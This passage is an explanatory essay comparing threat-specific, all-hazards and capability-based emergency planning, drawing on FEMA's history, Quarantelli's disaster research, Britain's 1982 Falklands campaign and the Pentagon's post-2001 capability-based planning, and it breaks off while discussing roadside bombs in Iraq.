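# Threat-specific, all-hazards and capability-based emergency planning

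## What threat-specific, all-hazards and capability-based planning mean

Emergency planning is the work that governments, hospitals, armed forces and companies do in advance so that they can act when something goes badly wrong. Planners can tie this work closely or loosely to particular dangers. A *threat-specific plan* deals with one named danger and has its own assumptions, tasks and equipment. *All-hazards planning* begins with the tasks that most emergencies share, such as warning people and moving supplies, and adds whatever a particular hazard needs. In *capability-based planning*, an organisation chooses what it must be able to do, tests that choice against a wide range of scenarios, and keeps the result within a budget.

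Suppose a city lies on a river, has a chemical plant at its edge, and expects an epidemic sooner or later. If it plans threat by threat, the river engineers write a flood plan, with pumps, sandbags and a map of the streets that flood first. The fire service and the plant's operators write a plan for a leak, with protective suits and decontamination showers. The health department writes an epidemic plan around tests, isolation wards and vaccines. All three plans may be good, but each also needs a way to warn the public, a room where the services can meet, extra staff, and someone with the legal power to close a road or a school. Planners working separately will arrange these things three times, and may commit the same buses and nurses to all three emergencies.

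| Task | Flood | Chemical leak | Epidemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the public | Hours or days ahead | Minutes, often after the release has begun | Repeated for months as advice changes |
| Moving and sheltering people | Clear low ground, open shelters | Clear the area downwind, or keep people indoors | Keep people apart |
| Medical care | Mostly injuries | Poisoning and burns, with decontamination before admission | Many patients over a long period, with isolation |
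| Special equipment | Pumps, sandbags, boats | Detectors, protective suits, showers | Tests, masks, vaccines |
| Communication between services, assessing the situation, calling in staff, coordination, authority to decide | Needed | Needed | Needed |

The case for all-hazards planning rests on the bottom row. The rows for warning, shelter and medical care are harder to classify, because each task has the same name in every column but different content. Israeli hospitals show one way to handle this. *Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness*, by Adini and colleagues, describes a national policy under which every hospital prepares on similar principles for mass casualties, poisonings and biological events. Patients arrive at similar admitting sites, staff go to the same posts as far as possible, and the hospital changes only what the hazard requires, such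 as isolation for an infection or decontamination for a chemical.

A city's *general capacity* is the people, stocks, communications and authority that are useful in many kinds of emergency. It includes *surge capacity*, the ability to quickly expand staff, supplies or services beyond their normal level, and *decision authority*, the settled legal and practical power to order action.

### The all-hazards plan as a document

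In the United States, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) teaches local officials a standard layout for emergency plans. FEMA's *Structuring the Plan* divides it into a basic plan, functional annexes and hazard-specific annexes. The basic plan outlines how the jurisdiction manages emergencies, including its broad policies and procedures. Each functional annex covers one activity, whichever hazard makes it necessary. For example, FEMA's *CPG 101 Functional Annex Content Guide Checklist* calls for the transportation annex to describe alternatives for when the usual systems are damaged or overwhelmed. A *hazard annex* contains what applies only to one hazard. The river city would put its decontamination procedure there, and would leave the telephone tree and the bus contracts in the functional annexes, where the flood and epidemic teams can also find them.

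FEMA did the most of any agency to spread the all-hazards layout, but it kept dedicated planning for a few dangers. In an earlier guide, FEMA told planners to address the unique aspects of a hazard inside the all-hazards plan and not in stand-alone plans. The guide still left in force the separate guidance for radiological emergencies and the chemical weapons stockpile.

All-hazards planning has two parts, according to the trade magazine Government Technology. Planners consider every hazard once, in a risk analysis, and then concentrate on the risks most likely to affect the community. They also build functions that most disasters call for, such as warning, evacuation and sheltering, which staff can adapt to something nobody expected. If the risk analysis wrongly drops a hazard, the city will have no annex for it and will have to rely on these functions alone. Many emergency managers mistakenly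 take "all hazards" to mean a plan for every eventuality, which the magazine points out no jurisdiction could afford even if it could foresee them all.

Capability-based planning overlaps with all-hazards planning, and health planners sometimes treat the two as the same thing, as *Measuring healthcare preparedness* (Marcozzi and Lurie, 2012) does. In defence the term has a narrower sense. It contrasts with *threat-based planning*, in which staffs size and equip forces against one or a few named enemies and wars, and its best-known method comes from the RAND analyst Paul Davis. Unlike an all-hazards plan, it requires planners to make hard choices within a budget. The river city would have to decide whether to buy twenty more buses or a second decontamination unit, given a range of possible floods, leaks and epidemics, including some it thinks unlikely. American civil defence officials reasoned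 this way in the 1970s. *Our Missing Shield* (Yoshpe, 1981), a history of the programme, quotes one of them, William Chipman. If planners knew that an enemy would strike only missile bases, a cheap system would be enough, and if they could count on a week or two of clear warning, they could put everything into evacuation. They knew neither, so Chipman's agency bought a mix of capabilities as a hedge.

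### Civil defence and the founding of FEMA

That agency, the Defense Civil Preparedness Agency, existed to protect Americans from nuclear attack. It worked under the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950, which did not mention federal help for states and cities preparing for peacetime disasters. Officials nevertheless held that money spent preparing for an attack could also help in a flood, and a Defense Department directive of July 1972 adopted this "dual use" as policy. Both kinds of emergency required the same sirens, emergency operating centres and salaried local planners. James Schlesinger, then Secretary of Defense, argued in 1975 that a local government ready for a nuclear emergency could presumably handle a hurricane. His argument still started from the worst threat rather than from the tasks that different emergencies share.

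Later that year the Ford administration tried to separate the two again by proposing to pay only for what nuclear preparedness required and leave natural disasters to the states. According to Yoshpe, the states and cities protested strongly, and the agency's director feared that many of them would stop taking part. The states and cities employed the people on whom any civil defence would depend, and those people worried about floods and hurricanes. Congress restored dual use by law in July 1976. The episode suggests a practical reason for all-hazards planning, which is that local governments will maintain a capacity they expect to use.

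Organisation was also a difficulty. In 1973 President Nixon broke up the Office of Emergency Preparedness, which left three federal agencies sharing the field, each with its own regional offices. President Carter merged them into FEMA, which was established on 1 April 1979. A second executive order that July made FEMA responsible for both emergency management and civil defence, as its *Under the Umbrella* recounts.

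The merger did not settle how to divide effort between preparing for attack and preparing for natural disasters. *Transfer of FEMA to the Department of Homeland Security* (Bea, 2002), a study for Congress, traces the dispute through the next decade. In 1981 Congress let states spend civil defence money on natural disasters only if this did not detract from preparation for attack. The Reagan administration then made grants depend on nuclear planning, and Washington and Oregon went without the money rather than comply. Inside FEMA, the national security staff and the natural disaster staff had little to do with each other. Bea connects this division with the slow federal response to Hurricane Andrew in Florida in 1992, when days passed before victims systematically received essential services, though he adds that state and local failures made matters worse. Congress did not write the all-hazards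 concept into the Civil Defense Act until 1993, and for the fourteen years before that, FEMA's spending reflected the concept much less than its formal organisation did.

### Quarantelli's argument for planning generically

Fear of nuclear war also led to much of the early research on disasters. In the 1950s, the American military funded academic studies of peacetime disasters because it wanted to know how civilians would react to nuclear and biological attack, as the encyclopedia article *Disaster Research* explains. The sociologist E. L. Quarantelli worked in that tradition. He was a founder of the Disaster Research Center, which began its field studies in 1963 at Ohio State University and later moved to Delaware. The centre's best-known idea appears in *A Perspective on Disaster Planning* (Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps, 1972), a report for the civil defence agency that drew on more than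 100 community disasters the centre had studied in seven years.

The idea is that a disaster sets a community two kinds of task. *Agent-generated demands* come from the hazard itself (the "agent"). Dynes and colleagues listed eight:

- warning
- preparations before impact
- search and rescue
- care of the injured and the dead
- welfare, meaning food, clothing and shelter
- restoring essential services
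- protection against continuing threats, such as fires or aftershocks
- community order, which includes directing traffic

*Response-generated demands* come from the effort to cope with a disaster. They are communication, continuing assessment of the situation, mobilising people and materials, coordination, and control and authority. A flood may call for sandbags and a radiation leak for medical examinations, but in both cases dozens of organisations that have never worked together must find out what is happening and divide up the work. Quarantelli (1994), in *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, cites a Canadian team's count of 346 organisations at the scene of a large fire near Nanticoke, Ontario, in 1990, and mentions another disaster to which 68 fire departments came.

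Quarantelli therefore argued that planning should be generic first, with special provisions for tasks such as decontaminating an irradiated area, and that one organisation should coordinate all of it. Response-generated demands occur in every disaster, so a community can prepare for them in advance. Agent-generated demands, which the hazard itself creates, vary more and leave more to be decided during the disaster, but general preparation can still cover many of them. Quarantelli held, for example, that people decide whether to believe a warning in much the same way whether it concerns a cyclone, a chemical spill or fallout. He endorsed Ronald Perry's list of six generic functions: warning, evacuation, sheltering, emergency medical care, search and rescue, and protection of property. All six meet agent-generated demands, so the distinction between the two kinds of demand does not determine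 what a general plan can cover and what needs an annex.

He also saw important differences between disasters in speed of onset, length of warning, duration, and the area and number of people affected. These differences cut across the usual categories. Most earthquakes and most explosions give no time to evacuate, though only earthquakes are natural. Two chemical accidents may have little in common if one substance burns and the other pollutes a river. His 1991 paper *Different Types Of Disasters And Planning Implications* argues more generally that planners should think of disasters as social occasions and pay less attention to their physics.

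The field studies also found little of the panic, looting and helplessness that officials expected. After a tornado in Flint, Michigan, in 1953, residents took most of the 927 casualties to hospital within four hours, with almost no help from formal organisations. When a tornado in Massachusetts left about 10,000 people homeless, fewer than 5 per cent turned to the public authorities for housing. With more than 535 field studies to draw on, Quarantelli (1993), in *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters*, attributed most problems to the organisations trying to help.

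In the same paper, Quarantelli saw "only a partial correlation" between preparing for disasters and managing them well, which is a reason not to put too much faith in any sort of plan. He based this on what researchers had seen in the field and gave no figure. He explained it partly by the poor quality of many plans, which cover a single hazard, leave out organisations that will turn up anyway, or assume people will behave in ways they never do. He also argued that managing a disaster takes a different skill from planning for one. He compared planning to strategy and managing to tactics, which depend on circumstances that nobody can specify beforehand. Fire crews, for example, train to arrive fast and act at once, and some have turned a minor accident into a major one by doing so at a spill of unknown chemicals. Quarantelli therefore valued the process of planning (meetings, drills and mutual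 aid agreements) well above the written document, which can leave a community believing it is ready when it is not.

There is strong evidence that organisations run into the same troubles after very different disasters. It is reasonable to infer that generic planning reduces those troubles, but watching disasters unfold is a weak way to test this. The work also contains differing positions on authority. Dynes and colleagues wrote in 1972 that coordination is impossible without some system of overall control. By 1994 Quarantelli was dismissing "who is in charge?" as mostly a worry of planners, and he thought a centralised system of authority impossible in a disaster. The two positions are compatible if authority means a known division of powers among many bodies, but they are hard to reconcile if it means one commander.

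The 1972 report concentrates on natural disasters in American communities and excludes riots and other conflicts in a footnote. Its preface says that a disaster with 10,000 casualties is so unlikely in the United States that imagining one only paralyses planners, and that they would do better to assume fewer than 100 deaths. Quarantelli himself said that catastrophes differ in kind from disasters and need somewhat different planning.

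### Hazards that share less with the others

Critics of all-hazards planning point to cases outside that evidence, such as deliberate attacks. Responders to a terrorist attack may have to work with police and foreign intelligence, and equipment meant for other hazards may be unsuitable. Bea gives the small example of an American city whose protective suits for chemical spills had bells that rang if the wearer stayed still for too long. The ringing could alert others to a collapsed rescuer, but members of the police tactical team feared it would give away their position.

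Slow and diffuse hazards are another. Bea quotes Roger Kasperson and David Pijawka, who argued in 1985 that technological hazards are often poorly understood, especially when the harm is chronic and people are exposed from many sources. A contaminated water supply that makes people ill over ten years has no moment of impact, and an operations centre is of little use until somebody notices the pattern of illness.

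Covid-19 made epidemics the main subject of dispute over all-hazards planning. In *The COVID-19 pandemic challenge to the All-Hazards Approach for disaster planning* (2021), Peleg, Bodas and colleagues took the pandemic as evidence that the approach has serious flaws. In *Top hazards approach*, three of the same researchers, Bodas, Kirsch and Peleg, argue that it often falls short in preparing the public and that a top-hazards approach would be better. Penta, Kendra, Marlowe and Gill drew the opposite lesson from the pandemic and defend the all-hazards approach in *A disaster by any other name*.

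Defenders of all-hazards planning reply that hazard annexes cover the differences between hazards, so a chemical attack would not be met with a communications plan alone. A 2025 review for Ireland's health planners, *A narrative literature review*, likewise argues that a country needs both the many elements of preparedness that are common to all hazards and specific measures for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents.

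The reply works well where the special measures can simply be added to the common ones, as decontamination showers can be added to a hospital entrance. It works less well where a hazard disrupts a shared task, such as sheltering. *Evolving Disaster Response Practices during COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that evacuation centres in India, Japan and the Philippines did not have enough masks, partitions or isolation space during the pandemic. An epidemic annex held by the health department would not have helped the people running a flood shelter, because the sheltering annex itself had to change. The study attributes the problem to planning for one hazard at a time, which supports all-hazards planning, provided that somebody has checked each shared function against each hazard. The reply is also weaker when most of the work is specific to one hazard. If nine-tenths of what a city must do in an epidemic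 is in the epidemic annex, the city is mostly relying on a threat-specific plan.

### Surprise, and three questions to ask of a case

Annexes help only with hazards that somebody foresaw, and events can differ from a plan in three ways. A *surprise of kind* is an event of a type the plan doesn't cover, as when the river city, ready for flood, leak and epidemic, loses its water supply to a computer failure. In 1994 Quarantelli was already telling planners to prepare for new kinds of disaster in computer operations and biotechnology. A *surprise of scale* is an event of the expected type that is much larger or smaller than planned for, such as the river rising two metres above the wall. A *surprise of timing* is an event that comes earlier or later than planners assumed, or when people and supplies are committed elsewhere, such as a flood during the epidemic.

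An event can be unexpected in its timing, kind or scale, and preparations do not handle all three equally well. A good flood plan may lose little of its value if the flood comes a month early, but be worthless in a computer failure. General capacity should handle an unexpected kind of event better than a specific plan does, though an event much larger than expected can exhaust it.

We can check whether preparations work this way in practice by looking at actual wars, disasters and epidemics. For each event, we can ask what people had prepared for, how the event differed from that in kind, scale or timing, and which of their preparations they used. The answers often come from the organisations involved, and Quarantelli warned that these organisations too often use their after-action reports to defend what they did.

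## The Falklands War of 1982: forces built for a different enemy

Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic, on 2 April 1982. The Argentine garrison surrendered on 14 June to a British force that had sailed 8,000 miles and landed on a hostile coast. Britain lost 255 lives. The British government had bought the force's ships, aircraft and training to fight the Soviet Union in Europe alongside its NATO allies.

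### What Britain had prepared for

The Defence Secretary, John Nott, had set out military priorities the previous June, in the Ministry of Defence's *The United Kingdom Defence Programme* (1981). He gave the armed forces four main roles: maintaining nuclear forces, defending Britain itself, keeping an army and air force in West Germany, and deploying naval forces in the eastern Atlantic and the Channel. Operations elsewhere came after these, as far as money allowed. Nott planned to spend more on defence, but equipment costs were outrunning the budget. He thought submarines and patrol aircraft were better value against the Soviet navy than more surface ships.

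Nott therefore proposed to reduce the number of destroyers and frigates from 59 to about 50. In the long term, the Navy would keep two of the three new small aircraft carriers, and it would retire the old carrier *Hermes*. It would also retire its two assault ships, from which marines launch their landing craft: *Intrepid* in 1982 and *Fearless* in 1984. He thought they were not likely to be needed enough to justify replacing them.

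The Navy had fought an earlier and harsher version of these cuts. Admiral Sir Henry Leach, the head of the Navy, appealed directly to the Prime Minister, Margaret Thatcher, in a minute that the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Defence (Defence budget) (Part 6)* (2011) dates to 18 May 1981. "War seldom takes the expected form," he wrote, and a strong navy gave flexibility for the unforeseen (reproduced in HuffPost's *Margaret Thatcher Iron Lady Archives*). Leach was defending his own service's budget, and he could have made the same argument against almost any cut. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Carrington, raised a more specific concern in June, when he warned Nott that withdrawing HMS *Endurance*, the ice patrol ship that was the only regular naval presence near the Falklands, would make Britain look less committed to defending them.

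Britain had only outline papers for the islands themselves. *Falkland Islands Review* (Franks, Barber and colleagues, 1983), the official inquiry into the government's conduct before the invasion, describes three, which the Chiefs of Staff approved in 1976, 1977 and September 1981. When the Chiefs approved the last one, the defenders were 42 lightly armed marines, a part-time local force and *Endurance*. The Chiefs estimated that surface ships would take about 20 days to arrive. They would want a carrier, four destroyers or frigates and up to a brigade of troops to deter a full invasion, and they could not be certain that such a force would retake the islands if Argentina already held them.

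Lord Lewin, Chief of the Defence Staff during the war, told the inquiry that none of these was a contingency plan in the military sense, meaning a detailed, regularly updated plan for one specified event. Some naval staff were uneasy about the lack of such a plan, but in February 1982 a senior officer reported that there was no enthusiasm in the ministry for writing one. In early March, Thatcher wrote "we must make contingency plans" on a telegram about threats in the Argentine press, and her office got no prompt reply.

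British officials expected Argentina to cut the islands' air service and fuel supply first, then press its case at the United Nations, and to take no military action before the second half of the year. They had estimated that a replacement sea service would cost about £8,000 a day. Argentina invaded months earlier than they expected, without taking the intermediate steps. Britain then had to fight without allies and far from any friendly airfield, a kind of war for which it had not designed its forces.

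### Seven weeks from decision to landing

Britain's first moves were small. On 29 March, with Argentine civilians already ashore on the dependency of South Georgia, Thatcher and Carrington decided to send a nuclear-powered submarine. A supply ship left Gibraltar the same day, and the fleet's commander told Rear Admiral John Woodward to be ready to detach a group of ships from an exercise off Gibraltar. On 30 March defence officials still advised against sending surface ships because they thought this would be provocative.

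Intelligence on 31 March pointed to a landing on 2 April. That evening Leach told Thatcher what size of force could probably retake the islands, and she told him to prepare it but did not yet commit to sending it. The Cabinet agreed at 7.30 p.m. on 2 April that it should sail. The first transport aircraft flew to Ascension Island the next day, and the carriers *Hermes* and *Invincible* left Britain on 5 April. Franks and colleagues concluded that the absence of detailed plans had not slowed the response, and these dates support that conclusion.

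The force grew to 28,000 men and more than 110 ships, according to the Ministry of Defence's report on the lessons of the war, *The Falklands Campaign* (1982). There were 44 warships, 22 ships of the Royal Fleet Auxiliary (the Navy's civilian-crewed supply service) and 45 merchant ships with volunteer crews. The liners *Canberra* and *Queen Elizabeth 2* carried troops, and trawlers swept mines. Dockyards added flight decks to merchant ships in days and equipped the ships to take on fuel at sea. Merchant ships carried 9,000 people, 100,000 tons of freight and 95 aircraft to the South Atlantic.

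Britain had no written plan for the war, but it did have contingency plans for using merchant ships to support the armed forces, and the ministry attributed this part of the response to them. Those plans resembled a functional annex in an all-hazards plan, since they covered moving troops and stores by sea, a task that a government might need to carry out in many wars.

Ascension, a British island 3,500 miles from the Falklands, became the forward base. Before the invasion, officials had thought it impracticable to reinforce the Falklands by air from there because of the distance, the difficulty of refuelling and the lack of an alternative airfield in bad weather. Engineers overcame some of these difficulties by adapting Hercules transports to refuel in flight, and the crews made some 40 supply drops to the task force, many on round trips of more than 25 hours. Each long sortie still tied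 up much of the available tanker fleet. Ascension was most useful in the simpler role of staging post. In more than 600 flights, transport crews carried some 6,600 tons of stores and over 5,800 people through the island.

The submarines arrived first, which let Britain declare an exclusion zone against Argentine warships on 12 April. On 2 May the submarine HMS *Conqueror* sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, and from then on Argentina's major warships stayed within 12 miles of their coast. British troops landed at San Carlos on the night of 20 May, seven weeks after the invasion, and took the capital, Port Stanley, in mid-June.

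### What carried over from the NATO role

Training carried over best to the Falklands. Britain's marines had practised landing in Norway, on NATO's northern flank, where they could expect similar weather and ground and would also have to manage without established ports. Special forces scouted and raided with the skills they would have used in a European war. Submarine crews who had trained to hunt the Soviet navy kept Argentina's smaller navy in harbour or close to shore.

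Much of the equipment also proved useful in the Falklands, sometimes in a new role. Infantry fired Milan anti-tank missiles at dug-in positions. Navy crews shot down five aircraft with the Sea Wolf system, which had been bought chiefly to stop missiles. Within a week, engineers converted ground-attack Harriers to carry air-to-air missiles. Conditions were in some ways easier than they would have been in Europe, since Argentina had almost no equipment for jamming radar.

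Command worked well because decision authority was clear, which had little to do with any particular enemy. A small group of ministers under Thatcher met almost daily with the Chief of the Defence Staff, set the limits within which commanders could act, and left the fighting to them. Communications were under more strain, and at times the volume of signals nearly exceeded the capacity of the links to the task force.

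The record on logistics is mixed. The Ministry of Defence says that the task force got everything it asked for, but only because it had first call on resources and drew on some stocks set aside for NATO. Crews used ammunition and missiles faster than planners had assumed, and the services' ability to support large forces outside the NATO area had been shrinking since the late 1960s. For some weeks, then, Britain was less ready for the war it considered most dangerous, because a Soviet crisis that spring would have drawn on the same stocks.

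The ministry was reporting on itself, and it concluded that the war did not invalidate its 1981 review. Its praise is therefore less persuasive than its admissions, the most serious of which concerns air defence.

### The missing early warning aircraft

Airborne early warning means carrying a radar in an aircraft so that it can detect targets further round the curve of the earth. A radar 80 feet up a ship's mast can detect an aircraft flying at 100 feet from about 27 miles away at best. At 550 miles an hour, the aircraft covers that distance in under three minutes. From 10,000 feet, the same radar could detect it at about 155 miles, nearly 17 minutes out, which is long enough to send a fighter to meet it.

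The task force had no such aircraft. In the eastern Atlantic, the Navy expected support from land-based aircraft and, when available, from American carriers. The government had already argued in 1966, when it cancelled a large new carrier, that the Navy could depend on American ones. Britain's small carriers in 1982 flew Sea Harriers and helicopters. There were no friendly airfields or American carriers near the Falklands.

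Argentine pilots sank six British ships.

| Ship | Date of attack | How Argentina attacked it | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sheffield*, destroyer | 4 May | Exocet missile fired from an aircraft | 20 |
| *Ardent* and *Antelope*, frigates | 21 and 23 May | Air attacks at San Carlos | 24 |
| *Coventry*, destroyer | 25 May | Low-level air attack off Falkland Sound | 19 |
| *Atlantic Conveyor*, merchant ship | 25 May | Two Exocets fired from aircraft | 12 |
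| *Sir Galahad*, landing ship | 8 June | Air strike at Fitzroy, which also damaged *Sir Tristram* | 50 |

The ministry said that the lack of early warning was a severe handicap against very low attacks, above all at San Carlos, where the surrounding hills confused the ships' radars. It also said that the task force was less able to intercept aircraft carrying Exocets before they fired. It did not blame any single loss on the lack of early warning, but the case for doing so is strongest for *Sheffield* and *Atlantic Conveyor*, which were hit by Exocets. Early warning might also have saved *Ardent*, *Antelope* and *Coventry*, which were lost to low attacks, but so might more fighters, since Argentine combat aircraft outnumbered the Sea Harriers by six to one. *Sir Galahad* is harder to classify, because the heavy loss of life there was partly due to troops still being on board when the cloud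 lifted.

Some of the harm was indirect. Commanders could not count on detecting low-flying aircraft, so they kept the carriers well east of the islands, which left the Sea Harriers less time on patrol. *Atlantic Conveyor* sank with three heavy-lift Chinook helicopters and six Wessex aboard. Without those Chinooks, commanders could not fly most of the 5th Infantry Brigade forward and had to send it by sea, which is why the Welsh Guards were aboard *Sir Galahad*.

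Engineers remedied the lack of early warning by fitting a patrol aircraft's radar to Sea King helicopters. They worked quickly, but the job took 11 weeks, slightly longer than the war. This qualifies the inquiry's finding that the lack of a plan did no harm. If staff officers had worked through an operation to retake the islands beforehand, they would have had to ask who would provide early warning, and work on the radar could have started in 1981.

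### How far general capacity explains the result

Britain had no threat-specific plan for the Falklands and won by using people, stocks, communications and authority that it could turn to a new purpose, which is good evidence for general capacity. But these forces came out of threat-based planning, not planning for the unexpected. British policy was that operations outside Europe should use forces whose main job was NATO. American defence officials would dispute the merits of threat-based planning after 2001, but American civil defence had worked on the same principle of dual use, in which capacity funded to meet the main threat is also available for other emergencies.

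The weakness of this arrangement is that planners also use the main threat to decide what to cut. Nott's review cut what mattered least against the Soviet Union, including both assault ships and *Hermes*, which the Navy would soon use in the Falklands. Before the invasion, the government announced that it would keep the assault ships, but it still planned to sell *Invincible*.

The date of the invasion was lucky for Britain, though perhaps less so than people often suppose. The Naval Review's *The Falklands* relays an account in which the Argentine leaders first proposed to invade between July and October 1982. With that delay, Britain would have been without *Endurance* and possibly a carrier, but its troops would have avoided a winter campaign. If the invasion had come two or three years later, with the 1981 programme carried out in full, Britain could have had no assault ships and one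 carrier fewer. Britain was also lucky that seven destroyers and frigates were already at sea off Gibraltar at the end of March, and that *Atlantic Conveyor* had delivered her Harriers before the Exocets struck. Many Argentine bombs hit ships and failed to explode, but this was only partly luck, because pilots were flying low to avoid the Navy's Sea Dart missiles and bombs released so low often had no time to arm.

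American help is harder to measure. The United States at first refused to take sides, hoping to restrain Argentina, but later helped with supplies. It also ran the airfield on Ascension and made the AIM-9L Sidewinder missile, two of Britain's most useful assets. Sea Harrier pilots scored 16 of their 20 confirmed kills with the AIM-9L, and would probably have shot down fewer aircraft with older missiles. The NATO plan had assumed an American carrier, but none came. An ally can supply missiles and fuel without joining a war, but lending a carrier and its crew would mean joining it.

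The forces Britain had built against the Soviet Union served well against Argentina, except where the original plan had relied on others for support. After the war, the government bought radar helicopters for its carriers and decided to keep *Invincible* so that two carriers would always be available at short notice.

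## The Pentagon's capability-based planning after 2001

Like the British before the Falklands, American planners during the Cold War built their forces mainly to fight the Soviet Union and expected to use them in smaller wars too. The Soviet collapse in 1991 left them without a main enemy. For the rest of the decade they planned against two lesser ones, North Korea and Iraq. In 2001 the Defense Department announced that it would base its plans on capabilities instead.

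### The two wars of the 1990s

In 1993 Secretary of Defense Les Aspin decided that the armed forces must be able to win two regional wars at nearly the same time. Planners normally planned for a North Korean invasion of South Korea and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. Each was a *point scenario*, a single version of a war with fixed assumptions about the warning time, the units on each side and the dates they would move.

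Davis's *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002) traces this way of planning to Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961. The idea was that forces able to beat the toughest enemy could also handle the others. Davis thought it had worked well enough against the Soviet Union, which could challenge the United States on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Scenarios involving Iraq and North Korea tested far fewer American abilities. Planners assumed larger armies than either country was likely to have, but that made the scenarios harder in only one respect.

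Other features of the scenarios made them easier for American forces. Commanders could expect some warning, since a large army is hard to gather unnoticed, and they could count on well-stocked bases near the fighting. Davis found it ironic that people called this worst-case planning, because a weaker enemy might be more dangerous if it attacked with little notice or frightened its neighbours into closing their airfields to American aircraft.

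Meanwhile the government was sending these forces to Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia and Kosovo. Johnson (2022), in *Ending the Ideology of the Offense, Part I*, recounts how these deployments strained a military designed for conventional war and working with a shrinking budget. Official critics had noticed the mismatch. Hoffman (2025), in *The Next National Defense Strategy*, quotes a commission set up by Congress in 1997 that suspected the two-war standard had become a way to justify existing forces. In 2001 another commission called for forces suited to stabilising foreign countries and protecting the United States.

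### How Davis's method works

Davis wanted planners to consider many possible wars and to treat the details of each as uncertain. They would start by listing conflicts by name only. His own list had 15, including a Chinese attack on Taiwan, a Russian invasion of the Baltic states and an American invasion of a "rogue state" to change its government. The list is mainly meant to widen planners' imagination, since they can infer little from a war's name about what their forces would have to do.

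Planners draw from the list the missions that several of these wars would require. Davis suggested seven, such as halting an invasion quickly, destroying vehicles that carry missiles, and attacking terrorist strongholds. He left out missions the services would prepare for anyway, such as the Air Force winning control of the air. A commander might be ordered to carry out any of the seven, so planners can ask whether the force could do it. That is a better measure than the number of aircraft they have bought.

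Next, planners vary the assumptions behind each mission. Davis sorted these into six groups:

- the political setting, including allies and warning
- each side's aims and strategy
- the size and type of the forces
- how well the forces fight
- terrain and weather
- technical assumptions, such as how fast an army can move

Each option is a possible package of forces, weapons and plans. Planners then test it against many combinations of these assumptions to see under which circumstances it succeeds, struggles or fails. Senior officials use the results to choose among the options within a budget.

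### An example: stopping an army within 100 kilometres

Davis illustrated the method with an army that crosses a border and meets little resistance on the ground. The army can advance 40 to 100 km a day. The United States wants to halt it within 100 km, using only aircraft and missiles, because stopping it any later would be too late in a country as small as Kuwait. Enemy air defences keep the aircraft away for the first days of the war. After that, each aircraft destroys a certain number of armoured vehicles a day, and the army stops when it has lost enough vehicles.

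If we ignore reinforcements, which Davis's own model includes, the sum is simple:

distance = speed × (delay + vehicles to destroy ÷ vehicles destroyed per day)

Suppose the army moves at 35 km a day and will stop after losing 1,000 vehicles. Its air defences hold out for one day, after which 100 aircraft destroy eight vehicles each per day. At 800 vehicles a day, they need 1.25 days to destroy 1,000. By then the army has moved for 2.25 days and covered about 79 km, so the defence succeeds. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, using values from Davis's analysis, and of adding another 100 aircraft.

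| Assumptions | Halt distance with 100 aircraft | Halt distance with 200 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 79 km | 57 km |
| Army moves at 70 km a day | 158 km | 114 km |
| Army stops only after losing 3,000 vehicles | 166 km | 101 km |
| Air defences hold out for five days | 219 km | 197 km |

In the first row, 100 aircraft are enough, but only because the assumptions are favourable. Under less favourable assumptions, buying more aircraft is sometimes a poor remedy. If the air defences hold out for five days, doubling the number of aircraft saves only 22 km, whereas suppressing or evading the defences within a day would save 140 km with no extra aircraft. Davis likewise concluded that forces able to act on the first day often matter more than the total size of the force.

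Planners can't check some of these assumptions even with good intelligence. They can count an army's vehicles from satellite images, for example, but can't measure its determination that way. Davis pointed out that the figure of 1,000 vehicles could describe a badly motivated army of five divisions that gives up after losing a fifth of its armour, or a determined army of two divisions that fights until it has lost half.

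To show how officials might choose within a budget, Davis made a scorecard with invented costs and scores. Existing forces scored 5 out of 10. An extra squadron of F-22 fighters raised the score to 6.2 for $600 million, and a package of small guided bombs did the same for $50 million. A permanent headquarters for joint operations raised it to 6.8 for $250 million. Half of each score came from performance in war, and the rest from the effect on managing the forces and on the behaviour of allies and enemies. Different weights would give a different ranking. Davis didn't think officials could leave the choice to a formula, and he advised them to look for options that ranked high under many weightings.

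### What the 2001 review said

The new approach became official policy in the Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001). The report is dated 30 September 2001, but officials had largely finished it before the attacks of 11 September. It announced a move from a "threat-based" to a "capabilities-based" model, which "focuses more on how an adversary might fight" than on who the adversary might be or where the war might occur.

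Davis wrote for the Office of the Secretary of Defense and intended his method to put the review into practice, but his method gives the enemy and the place more weight than the review's wording does. Both matter a great deal to him because planners must vary their assumptions about allies, bases, distances and terrain. He called the contrast with threat-based planning a red herring, since nobody was proposing to spend nearly $400 billion a year on insurance against the abstract possibility of a threat. His objection was to plans built on one or two fixed versions of a war.

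The two documents also differ on money. Davis made the budget part of his definition of capability-based planning. Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, wrote in his foreword to the review that the country could afford whatever it needed to deter future adversaries, although the main text described resources as always finite. The review called for advantages in broad areas such as space, information operations and access to distant theatres. Judging when the armed forces have enough of these is harder than judging whether they can stop an army within 100 km.

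The review also broke less with the 1990s than its language suggested. The department still required forces that could defeat two enemies in overlapping wars. It added that the president should be able to choose a decisive victory in one of them, possibly including regime change or occupation.

### Iraq and the roadside bomb

The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003 to change its government. Davis and the review had both foreseen such a war but had said little about what might follow it. None of Davis's seven missions was to hold a country for years against insurgents, though he mentioned in passing that the Army might need units able to keep up anti-terrorist operations in cities. The military's concept at the time, Rapid Decisive Operations, was meant to bring victory without a long campaign. The invasion matched what planners had imagined, but the occupation was a different kind of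 conflict from the one they had expected, because American troops were fighting scattered insurgents instead of an army. It also lasted far longer than the concept had envisaged.

Insurgents soon began attacking American vehicles with mines and home-made bombs. These attacks were predictable. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), mines had caused 70 per cent of American vehicle losses in Vietnam and 60 per cent in Somalia. A 1994 report on the Somalia operation described the Humvee, the standard light vehicle, as a death trap if it hit an anti-tank mine, even with extra armour. Before the invasion, the Army warned its commanders to expect remote-controlled roadside bombs in Iraq.

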